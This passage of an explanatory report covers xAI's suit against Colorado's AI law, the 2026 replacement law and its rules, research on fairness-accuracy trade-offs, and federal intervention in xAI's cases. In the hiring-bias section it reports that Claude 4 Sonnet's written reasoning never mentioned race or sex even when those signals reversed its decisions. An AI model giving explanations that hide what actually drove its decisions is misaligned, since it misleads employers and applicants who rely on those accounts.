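The order also covers any law Colorado enacted in the same legislative session "replacing or amending" the 2024 law. The 2026 law fits, though someone could object on the technicality that Polis signed it just after the session ended. The wording might also cover a separate 2026 law on chatbot safety. That law adds its requirements to the same part of Colorado's statutes, according to the Colorado Attorney General's web page on its new rules, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

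The amnesty's end depends on xAI filing its motion. If xAI never filed, the court would have no motion to rule on, and on a literal reading the amnesty would never end. A judge would be unlikely to allow this, since the order requires xAI to file, and Weiser could ask the court to lift the stay. xAI could also drop its own claims without anyone's permission, because Weiser has not yet filed an answer, and that would remove most of the reason for the stay.

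### Misreports of the stay

An anonymous online summary, *Colorado's Impending AI Law Thrown Into More Doubt By Court Ruling*, called Chung's order a temporary restraining order, but xAI never asked for one in Colorado. A temporary restraining order is an emergency measure that a judge grants only after the plaintiff shows a need for immediate protection. It normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the court extends it.

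The headline of NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) is accurate in a narrow sense, because the agreement became a court order and Weiser could face contempt proceedings if he broke it. But a reader would naturally assume that the state had fought and lost. Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, in the Rocky Mountain Voice, correctly stresses that Weiser agreed to the freeze himself. However, it says Domenico approved the freeze within hours, when Chung approved it three days later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) is more careful, naming Chung and explaining that all three parties had asked for the pause.

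xAI's lawsuit over Minnesota's "nudification" ban shows what a contested request looks like. There xAI did ask for a temporary restraining order, and the judge refused it on July 31 because xAI had waited until three days before the law took effect. On September 4 the judge also denied a preliminary injunction, mainly because of the delay and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. Colorado could not easily have made the same complaint about delay, since xAI sued there almost twelve weeks before the 2024 law was due to start.

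### How the 2026 law passed

On May 1, four days after the stay, Robert Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced Senate Bill 26-189 in the Colorado Senate to replace the 2024 law, which Rodriguez had also introduced. Majority Leader Monica Duran and Assistant Majority Leader Jennifer Bacon sponsored it in the House. All four are Democrats in leadership posts, but several Republican senators cosponsored the bill.

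The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the bill met little resistance. A Senate committee approved it 5 to 0 on May 5, and the full Senate passed it 34 to 1 two days later. The House passed an amended version 57 to 6 on May 9. The Senate accepted the House's changes on May 12, again by 34 to 1, and Polis signed the bill on May 14. The 2024 law had passed by much narrower margins.

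### When the repeal takes effect

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets an effective date of January 1, 2027 for almost all of its provisions, apparently including the repeal of the 2024 law. Only a few provisions, mostly about rulemaking and funding, took effect at once. Read literally, the act left the 2024 law on the books when that law's own start date came on June 30, and for six months after that. Lawyers and officials, however, usually treat the 2024 law as repealed from the moment Polis signed its replacement.

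The legislature's web page lists May 14 as the effective date, and no court has had to choose between the two readings. But the draft rules of August 11 give the literal reading some support. In them, the Colorado Department of Law (2026), which the attorney general heads, cited the rulemaking section of the 2024 law as one source of its authority, which makes most sense if that section was still in force. The department may also have needed that section because of how the 2026 law was drafted. The new law's general rulemaking power is in subsection 5 of its enforcement section, but the list of provisions taking effect at once includes subsection 6 instead, which is about adding parties to lawsuits. This looks like a numbering mistake.

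The stay makes the gap nearly harmless in practice, because Chung's order stops the attorney general from pursuing anyone over those six months. If the order had protected only xAI, every other company using AI to make important decisions in Colorado would have had reason to worry about enforcement for that period.

### What the 2026 law changed

The new law covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or other output about an individual. Its duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

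The biggest change is that companies no longer have a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law no longer uses that term, so the diversity exemption, which was an exception to its definition, is gone too. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* counts risk-management programs and impact assessments among the controversial requirements that the legislature also dropped.

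| Subject | 2024 Colorado law | 2026 Colorado law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty concerning discrimination | Reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | None |
| Decisions covered | Eight kinds | Seven; legal services dropped |
| Company's own checks | Risk-management program and yearly impact assessment | None, but records for three years |
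| Report of discrimination to attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, data, limits, discrimination risks and testing for them | Uses, data categories, known limits and risks, instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Yes, with a description of the system | Yes; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, and the system's contribution | Description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
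| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Chance to fix a violation | Defense for companies that found and fixed it themselves | 60 days after a notice from the attorney general, until 2030 |
| Exemption for small businesses | From some duties, below 50 employees | None based on size |

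The two laws would look similar at first to the bookkeeping applicant in Pueblo. The furniture chain would still have to tell her that it uses such software, perhaps through a link on the application page. If it rejected her, it would have 30 days to describe the decision and the program's role in it. She could then ask for the program's name, its developer, and the categories and sources of data it used. She could also correct a wrong employment date and ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

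But the chain would no longer have to tell her its principal reasons. The Colorado Senate Democrats' press release *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* quotes one supporter as saying that rejected people "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". The act does not quite require this. A company could accurately describe the software's role ("it ranked the applicants, and we interviewed the top 20") without mentioning gaps in employment.

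The new law also would not require the chain to check whether it was interviewing a smaller share of women than of men. If that difference violated existing discrimination law, the applicant could still sue under that law. The 2026 law would then require the court to divide the fault between the chain and the software company. The software company is liable only for uses it intended, promoted or agreed to, and only if the program materially influenced the decision. The legislature also voided contract terms that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto the other party, so a large software company can't make its customers pay its share.

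The threat of public enforcement is modest. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation is knowing, repeated or impossible to fix. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Why Colorado repealed the 2024 law

xAI and the Justice Department attacked the duty of care and the diversity exemption in April, and by the middle of May the legislature had voted to remove both. It is tempting to conclude that the lawsuit worked. The dates support a smaller claim.

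The main design choice in Senate Bill 26-189, dropping the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination, predates xAI's lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't explain it. The governor's AI Policy Working Group had already dropped the duty in its March draft, which has the same title as the bill and defines automated decision-making technology in almost the same words. That draft followed almost two years of promised changes, and the bill that passed largely completed the group's plan.

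Federal pressure beyond the lawsuit is harder to rule out. Trump's December 2025 order, issued three months before the draft appeared, named Colorado and threatened states with the loss of broadband money. Polis had already formed the working group in October, so the order did not cause him to start over. It could have influenced what the group was willing to give up, but no public document shows whether it did.

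The strongest argument that the lawsuit influenced the repeal is the timing. Earlier attempts to rewrite the law had failed, and no legislator had introduced the working group's draft when xAI sued. A bill appeared 22 days later, a week after the Justice Department joined the suit, and passed almost unanimously. Legislators who had been content to leave the law alone might well have reconsidered once the federal government opposed it.

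A more ordinary explanation is the legislative calendar. The session was about to end and the 2024 law was due to take effect on June 30, so legislators who wanted changes had to make them by mid-May or hope for another special session. The legislature had rushed the 2024 law through in the same way.

The stay arguably weakens the case that the lawsuit caused the repeal. Once Weiser had agreed not to enforce the law, companies no longer faced penalties on June 30, and the legislature could have waited until 2027, but it went ahead with the repeal anyway. The prospect of repeal had also helped produce the stay. According to Law360's case summary of *X. AI LLC v. Weiser*, Weiser agreed to hold off on enforcement while the state finished its rules and legislators considered replacing the law. The court order mentioned a replacement law before anyone had introduced one.

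Coleman explained that the bill "reflects years of work to find the right policy framework for Colorado". CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* also describes efforts to revise the 2024 law since the year it passed. Still, Democratic leaders had an obvious reason not to give Elon Musk or the Trump administration credit, so their silence about the lawsuit is weak evidence that it did not matter.

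The votes are even less informative about motive. A Republican who disliked regulation, a Democrat who feared losing in court, and someone who thought the new bill was better could all have voted yes. Support also came from outside business. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group, testified in favor at the Senate committee hearing on May 5, according to the hearing summary by the Colorado General Assembly (2026).

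Colorado would probably have replaced the law without xAI's lawsuit, though perhaps not in May. Emails between the sponsors, or successive drafts of the bill from March and April, could change that judgment if they showed that the sponsors gave something up because of the suit.

### Rules for the new law

The 2026 law requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, on what companies must tell people after an adverse decision and on the rights to correction and human review. He may also define "materially influence" by rule. Weiser's office took informal comments until July 13 and filed its first formal draft on August 11. It planned to publish a revision by September 23, but the interim draft is dated October 6. The office held a public hearing on October 26, the last day announced for written comments.

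The interim draft presumes that a deployer relied on a program's output if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker looked at it, and the decision matched it. The deployer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information.

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. If the furniture chain's program ranks an applicant last and a recruiter who has read her whole file also rejects her, the presumption applies even if the ranking made no difference. The objection is partly fair, and the statute does require that the output affect the outcome. But the chain, unlike the applicant, can see how the recruiter reached the decision,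 so making it produce the evidence is defensible, provided that the chain can rebut the presumption in practice.

The Chamber has other complaints about the detail:

- Deployers would have to identify their sources of personal data by name, down to particular data brokers, schools and employers. Crenshaw argues that the statute calls for less and would accept categories such as "public records". The statute's phrase is "types, categories, and sources", which could support either reading.
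- A person who asks for access to personal data would receive the program's final score or ranking. Crenshaw warns that people could use scores to work out how a fraud-detection model operates.
- If someone else holds the relevant data, the deployer would have 15 days to list every such company and explain how to contact it. The Chamber wants 45 days and a duty to name only the direct supplier.

Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified on October 26 that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

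Business groups in technology, banking and other industries also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Weiser's office answered such requests in a cover letter to the interim draft, promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first and to use its discretion while companies adjust. Crenshaw points out that such a promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules or some other firm grace period.

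For now, Chung's stay gives companies firmer protection than the cover letter. It also covers the 2026 law, so the attorney general can't enforce that law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. In the example with rules adopted on December 15, that gave companies until mid-April. The uncertainty makes budgeting harder, because the length of the grace period depends on how quickly xAI files and a judge rules.

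The attorney general appears not to have issued final rules by early December 2026. The signed act does not make the law's January 1 start conditional on those rules, although Davis Polk describes it that way. If he is late, companies will have to meet the statute's duties without the rules meant to explain them. In *A view from DC*, a November 20 column for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still told companies to treat January 1 as the deadline.

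### What remains of the case

The only new docket entry between the stay and mid-November concerned a lawyer's withdrawal on October 2. xAI had not filed a motion for a preliminary injunction or an amended complaint. It had not missed a deadline, because its 28 days to file start only when the state adopts final rules. If that happened on December 31, xAI would have until January 28.

xAI will need a different complaint if it wants to go on. A federal court does not rule on a repealed law merely to say who was right, and the 2026 law lacks most of what xAI attacked. The duties to give customers documents and to explain decisions remain, so the compelled-speech claim has a target. It is a smaller one, closer to the California law on training data that a judge declined to block. xAI could also call "materially influence" and "commercially reasonable" vague, though the rules may answer part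 of that.

The new law may have created its own problem under the Commerce Clause. It exempts many health care providers from most of its requirements when they treat patients, but only if they operate from a location in Colorado. A Utah clinic that treats Coloradans by video would not get the exemption available to a competitor in Denver. States generally may not favor local businesses this way. The Utah clinic would be a much better plaintiff than xAI, which is not a health care provider and might not have standing to raise the issue.

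Colorado's repeal weakened the Justice Department's case more than xAI's. The department's two counts attacked the duty of care and the diversity exemption, and the new law contains neither. The department could try to apply its argument about pressure on companies to the provision that divides fault between developers and deployers. But that provision depends on Colorado's older discrimination laws, so the department would in effect be challenging those.

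Any response to xAI's motion will come from Weiser's successor, who takes office on January 12, 2027. Term limits prevented Weiser from seeking a third term. Because xAI sued him in his official capacity, federal court rules will substitute the new attorney general automatically, and the stay will bind that person too. The successor could defend the 2026 law, revise the rules or negotiate a further pause with xAI. If Weiser adopted the rules on December 15, xAI's motion would be due on the successor's first day.

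## Studies of whether reducing bias makes AI less accurate

One factual premise behind the federal campaign is that correcting an AI system for bias makes its results false or less accurate. Colorado repealed the 2024 law before any court could hear evidence on that premise. Computer scientists have studied the question for about a decade and have found that reducing disparities sometimes lowers accuracy, but often has little or no effect on it.

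### When fairness measures conflict

The best-known mathematical results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The program's maker replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

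Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with one equation. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of high-risk ratings that prove right, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the program misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly rates high-risk. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but p is not, FPR has to differ. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, p, the share of defendants who reoffended, was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Suppose a program is right about 60% of the people it rates high-risk in each group and misses 40% of the reoffenders in each. The equation then gives false alarm rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white ones. A developer can equalize those rates only by making PPV or FNR differ between the groups, or by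 predicting perfectly.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions. First, a score of 70% should mean a 70% chance of the outcome in both groups. Second, people who will have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups. Third, the same should hold for people who won't. No method can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal rates of the outcome or the score predicts every outcome correctly. Even meeting them approximately requires data close to one of those two cases.

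This gives xAI's vagueness claim some support, because a company that satisfies one reasonable measure of fairness may have to fail another. It also fits the Justice Department's allegation that there is always some disparity to find. But the theorems concern conflicts between fairness measures, and they do not show that a company loses accuracy when it narrows a gap in selection rates, which is where a disparate-impact case usually starts. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one measure over another, and they note that human decision-makers face the same conflict.

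### Two equally accurate models

Accuracy and equal selection rates can conflict too. Suppose 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply for jobs with an employer. By the employer's measure, 180 of the A applicants (30%) and 80 of the B applicants (20%) would do the job well. A perfectly accurate program would select exactly those people, so its selection rates would be unequal. To equalize the rates, it would have to reject some applicants who would do the job well or select some who wouldn't.

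But real programs already make mistakes, and two programs can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. In the invented example below, models 1 and 2 each get 800 of the 1,000 applicants right.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 180 (30%) | 162 (27%) | 150 (25%) |
| Selected from group B | 72 (18%) | 92 (23%) | 100 (25%) |
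| B's rate divided by A's | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Suitable applicants selected | 156 | 157 | 145 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 96 | 97 | 105 |
| Suitable applicants missed | 104 | 103 | 115 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 78% |

The ratio in the third row is the basis of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, so model 1 fails and model 2 passes. Technical researchers still use the threshold. For example, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) counts any ratio below 0.80 as a failure.

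The four-fifths rule works badly in small applicant pools, where one more interview can change the result. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which uses data from a vendor of hiring algorithms, therefore also requires a statistically significant gap and analyzes each job separately. If both groups had the same chance of selection, luck would produce a gap as large as model 2's about 15 times in 100, but one as large as model 1's less than once in 10,000. Even when the gap is statistically significant, failing the rule does not prove illegal discrimination.

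The federal government is withdrawing the guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to them from its regulations on July 31, 2026, following the Justice Department's June opinion, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The EEOC projected in its agenda that it would take final action to rescind the guidelines in November, effective in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. It had not issued a final rule when the article appeared.

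An employer could choose model 2 over model 1 without losing accuracy. But suppose its developers had found only models 1 and 3. Model 3 selects the same share of each group, but it gets 20 more applicants wrong and selects 11 fewer suitable people. The federal objection has some force here, and the law is unsettled. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) reports that some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the EEOC has suggested that "comparably effective" is enough.

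How accurate must a program be before no equally good alternative can exist? Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, derived a threshold. They measure a program's usefulness, U, as the share of suitable applicants it selects minus the share of unsuitable ones it selects, with a weight λ on the second kind of error. A rule with equal selection rates and at least the same usefulness exists whenever U is no higher than:

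U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable applicants, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares of each group that are suitable. With λ set to 1, the employer's threshold is about 0.95. Model 1 selects 60% of the suitable applicants and 13% of the unsuitable ones, so its score is only 0.47.

In theory, that leaves a lot of room for fairer alternatives. But the proof assumes the designer knows in advance how every applicant would perform, which no employer does. It refutes the argument that a fairer alternative is mathematically impossible, though a developer still has to find one.

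### Searches on real data

Laufer and colleagues also tried a simple search, training 10,000 versions of each model by resampling the training data or changing a random starting number. They drew up to 100 versions at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one dataset, and tested it on another. None of the models used the protected characteristic to make its selections.

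The first dataset, called Adult, is a standard test in which a model predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The search narrowed the gap with every type of model:

- With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, resampling narrowed the gap by about 1 percentage point and usefulness rose slightly.
- With a single decision tree, the gap narrowed by 4.5 points, with no statistically significant change in usefulness.
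- With logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, the gap narrowed by 1.7 points but usefulness fell.

On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference. The gains are modest and come from a crude method, and they do not show that an employer could always raise a ratio from 0.60 to 0.85.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that reducing bias caused a negligible loss of accuracy in several areas where governments use predictions to allocate limited help. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), on property tax assessments, cites cases where researchers improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting biased data. However, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, cite a study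 of credit markets in which machine learning improved predictions but widened racial disparities, because some groups gained more than others.

One real-world test involved the lender Upstart, which agreed to let an independent monitor examine its underwriting model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. It then tried every subset of the model's inputs, adjusted its settings, and found several alternatives with smaller disparities. Their performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around Upstart's own. Black and colleagues describe the episode in a 2024 article and treat it as proof that such searches work. Upstart, which had the same figures, answered that the alternative would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined the monitor's approach. The two sides disagreed about how small a loss of accuracy must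 be before it can be disregarded.

Lenders differ in how much performance they will give up for a fairer model. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Most described a cruder method, removing one input at a time and retraining. Some modelers refused any loss, rejecting an alternative that scored 0.49 against a baseline of 0.50. One interviewee found this hard to reconcile with letting models degrade by 2.5% or 5% for other reasons before retraining them.

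Lenders did this work mainly because they expected federal examiners to check it. After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate-impact liability from its main regulation on credit discrimination, so lenders may now search less.

### Choosing a model or adjusting scores

An employer that replaces model 1 with model 2 selects 18 fewer people from group A and 20 more from group B. If neither model uses group membership, applicants with identical résumés would get the same result whichever group they belong to. If the employer instead kept model 1 and lowered the passing score for group B, two people with identical résumés could get different results because of their group. Federal law already forbids lowering the passing score for one group on employment tests.

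In their 2024 article, Black and colleagues base their legal argument on this difference. They reason that a developer comparing models, unlike Harvard's admissions officers, makes no decision about an individual based on race. They concede that some other techniques, such as training a model to equalize selection rates, may raise legal concerns.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel would not accept the distinction, since it objects even to race-neutral changes if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Equal accuracy may strengthen that objection, because an employer choosing between two equally accurate models must have some other reason to prefer model 2, and here that reason is its effect on the two groups. The research can therefore address the claim about false results without settling the constitutional question.

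Because of the same legal worry, many lenders keep information about race away from the people who build a model and let a separate team test it for disparities. One lender gives its modelers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it. A lawyer there explained that 150 runs could become "a backhanded way of getting to the demographic information". Researchers generally find that methods for correcting bias work better when they can use demographic data in training, but many lenders avoid methods that do so. A stricter rule against race-conscious modeling could make it harder to reduce disparities without losing accuracy.

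### Experiments with résumés and language models

Most experiments on language models test only whether a model's answer changes when researchers send it the same résumé under different names. As in the GPT-4 test on medical cases, a consistent gap looks more like disparate treatment than disparate impact. Removing the gap does not require the model to output anything false about an applicant.

In one of the largest tests, Gao and colleagues made four pairs of invented applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Fourteen models each judged all 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs of men and women.

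| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 points in favor of white names | 1.92 points in favor of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | 5.80 points in favor of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points in favor of Black names | 2.12 points in favor of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 points in favor of Black names | 0.18 points in favor of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No significant gap | No significant gap |

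GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white names was somewhat larger than the 1.6 points researchers had measured among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. No later model significantly favored white names or men. The largest preference for Black names was 3.01 points, in Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. Grok-4.1-fast, an xAI model, favored Black names by 0.40 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the testing of fourteen models.

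Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two applicants in about 15% of pairs, but many of those differences canceled out, so the average gap can hide how often a name matters. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training reversed the earlier bias. However, they compared finished models and did not test training methods, and only one of their models dates from 2023.

The size of the bias also depends on the setting. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used real résumés from information technology workers and told every model not to discriminate. In simple tests, these instructions nearly eliminated bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, with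 models favoring Black over white candidates and women over men. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Removing the diversity language from Meta's company description made little difference.

An employer that relied on the models' explanations would have missed the bias. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the demographic signal reversed the decision on 63 résumés, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

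Karvonen and Marks then tried to correct the bias inside four open models. They compared the models' internal activity for Black and white applicants, and for male and female applicants, to find the patterns that differed by race or sex. They shifted those patterns to a neutral midpoint while a model was judging a résumé. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1.

The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check whether the correction made the models less accurate. Scores fell very little for Mistral Small (0.10 points) and Gemma-2 27B (0.48 points), by 1.11 points for Gemma-3 27B, and by a noticeable 3.71 points for Gemma-3 12B. But MMLU does not measure whether a model picks good employees, and the researchers did not test that.

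This method also fits the Justice Department's theory poorly. It uses race and sex to find the patterns, but then reduces how much race and sex affect each decision. In these tests, it mostly stopped models from favoring Black and female applicants, so a company trying to treat white men equally might need the same kind of adjustment.

Other studies have found hiring biases that run in different directions. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites earlier work by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models reproduced many of the gender and race disparities of older hiring software. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews past work, including a test of 22 models across 70 professions that found a preference for women in nearly all of them, and a study in which ChatGPT's evaluations followed the gendered wording of job advertisements. *Quantifying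 Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them. A developer that only tried to raise women's selection rates would miss the pay gap and could worsen unfairness to men.

### Accuracy in hiring

According to *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), most hiring studies test fairness but not whether the model picks the better candidate, partly because real hiring data have no definitive right answer. Researchers get around this by inventing candidates whose qualifications they control.

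*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested six setups of open models on résumé screening. The best, using Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.781 for identifying stronger candidates, but it reversed 29.6% of its choices between two candidates when the researchers changed only the wording, layout or polish of the résumés. A setup using Mistral-7B scored 0.644 and reversed 41.4%. Any accuracy lost by correcting bias has to be compared with results that are already unreliable.

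Laboratory tests also leave out much of what employers do. Gao and colleagues gave the models a job title but no full job description, and required a one-word answer. An employer might instead rank applicants, set its own cutoff and have a recruiter read the files. A class action against Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, may provide evidence about systems in use. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

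Even with perfect access to a deployed system, researchers would still have to decide what it should predict. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test under civil rights law is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. The furniture chain could train its program to predict which bookkeepers make few errors, which ones stay for two years, or which ones past recruiters liked. A program can predict recruiters' preferences very accurately and still reproduce their prejudices. The chain also never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it cannot fully check its mistakes.

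Changing what a model predicts can reduce a disparity without new data. In their 2024 article, Black and colleagues describe research on models that choose tax returns for audit. When the models predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether a taxpayer had committed fraud, the disparate impact fell. Either kind of model could be accurate about what it predicts without having to produce a false result.

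## Did the government side with a billionaire?

Much of the criticism of the federal government depends on who sued Colorado. Critics charge that the Justice Department used a power Congress created for civil rights cases to help Elon Musk's company, xAI, defeat a state consumer protection law. Musk had spent more on Donald Trump's presidential campaign than any other donor.

### Who made the charge

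The Coloradans with the most reason to make this charge do not appear to have made it publicly. Weiser's spokesman, Lawrence Pacheco, declined to comment when the department joined the case, according to the Miami Herald. At the time, Weiser was agreeing with xAI to pause enforcement and legislators were preparing to rewrite the law, so a public fight over Musk would have helped neither.

The bluntest accusations concern xAI's other lawsuits. Laura Thoms, a lawyer at the environmental law group Earthjustice, said the administration had "gone out of its way to shield Elon Musk's company, xAI, from liability". Earthjustice, which represents xAI's opponents in the case, published her statement in a press release, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). The commentator Klasfeld (2026) wrote in *Saturday Rewind* that the administration and Musk "have joined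 forces once again", this time against a Minnesota law.

Civil rights and consumer groups have mostly made a broader complaint that doesn't depend on Musk's donations to Trump. Brown (2026) reports in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* that civil rights advocates fear federal policy will hinder states from regulating discriminatory AI. Wharton's *The Colorado AI Act, xAI, and the DOJ* describes critics who think the administration is trading accountability and consumer protection for fast commercial growth.

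The accusation about Musk in particular depends on a pattern. Between April and August 2026, the Justice Department stepped into three lawsuits involving xAI and took a position that suited the company each time. In that period it did not step into xAI's California suit.

| Case | Federal step | Legal ground | Stated reason | Courts' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Weiser (Colorado) | Joined as a plaintiff, April 24 | Civil Rights Act of 1964; Equal Protection Clause | The law pushes companies to discriminate and threatens US leadership in AI | Intervention granted unopposed; no ruling on the merits |
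| NAACP v. xAI (Mississippi) | Moved to join and dismiss, June 15; asked for a declaration, October 23 | Clean Air Act; the president's executive power | National security, energy and AI policy | Intervention granted, dismissal refused; no ruling found on the declaration |
| xAI v. Ellison (Minnesota) | Statement of interest, August 18 | Attorney general's power to present federal interests in court | The law goes further than federal law; heavy state rules could slow AI | Trial judge refused an injunction; appeals court granted one |
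| xAI v. Bonta (California) | None found | None | None | Trial judge refused an injunction; appeal pending |

Only the Colorado case involved the Justice Department's civil rights powers. In Mississippi, the department's environmental lawyers asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit brought by the NAACP, a civil rights organization.

### The gas turbines in Mississippi

xAI powers one of its data centers, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP alleges that xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech, installed turbines there in late 2025 without the air permits that federal law requires. By April 2026 there were at least 27, according to the complaint, which Stan (2026) summarizes in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. They could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. By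 October the number had grown to 69, as Lin (2026) reports in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, and Earthjustice put the plant's capacity for those emissions at more than 5,000 tons.

The NAACP sued on April 14, five days after xAI sued Colorado. It sued under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce the law. It wants a judge to stop the turbines until xAI gets permits, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, payable to the US Treasury.

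xAI has a reasonable-sounding defense. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines needed no permits, because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than a year. The regulator later let some of them run for another five months, and it maintains that xAI is complying with state rules.

The Justice Department's response was a peculiar maneuver. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), filed on June 15, it asked to join the case as a plaintiff, formally on the NAACP's side, so that it could end the case. The argument went as follows:

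1. The Clean Air Act lets the United States join any citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time".
2. Under the federal court rules, a plaintiff may drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint, and xAI had not yet answered.
3. The Constitution gives the president the power to execute federal law, which includes deciding when not to seek penalties.
4. The government may therefore drop the whole case, even though the NAACP objects.

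The first two steps are uncontroversial statements of the rules. The problem is the inference that a party that joins a case can control it. The second rule normally lets plaintiffs abandon only their own claims.

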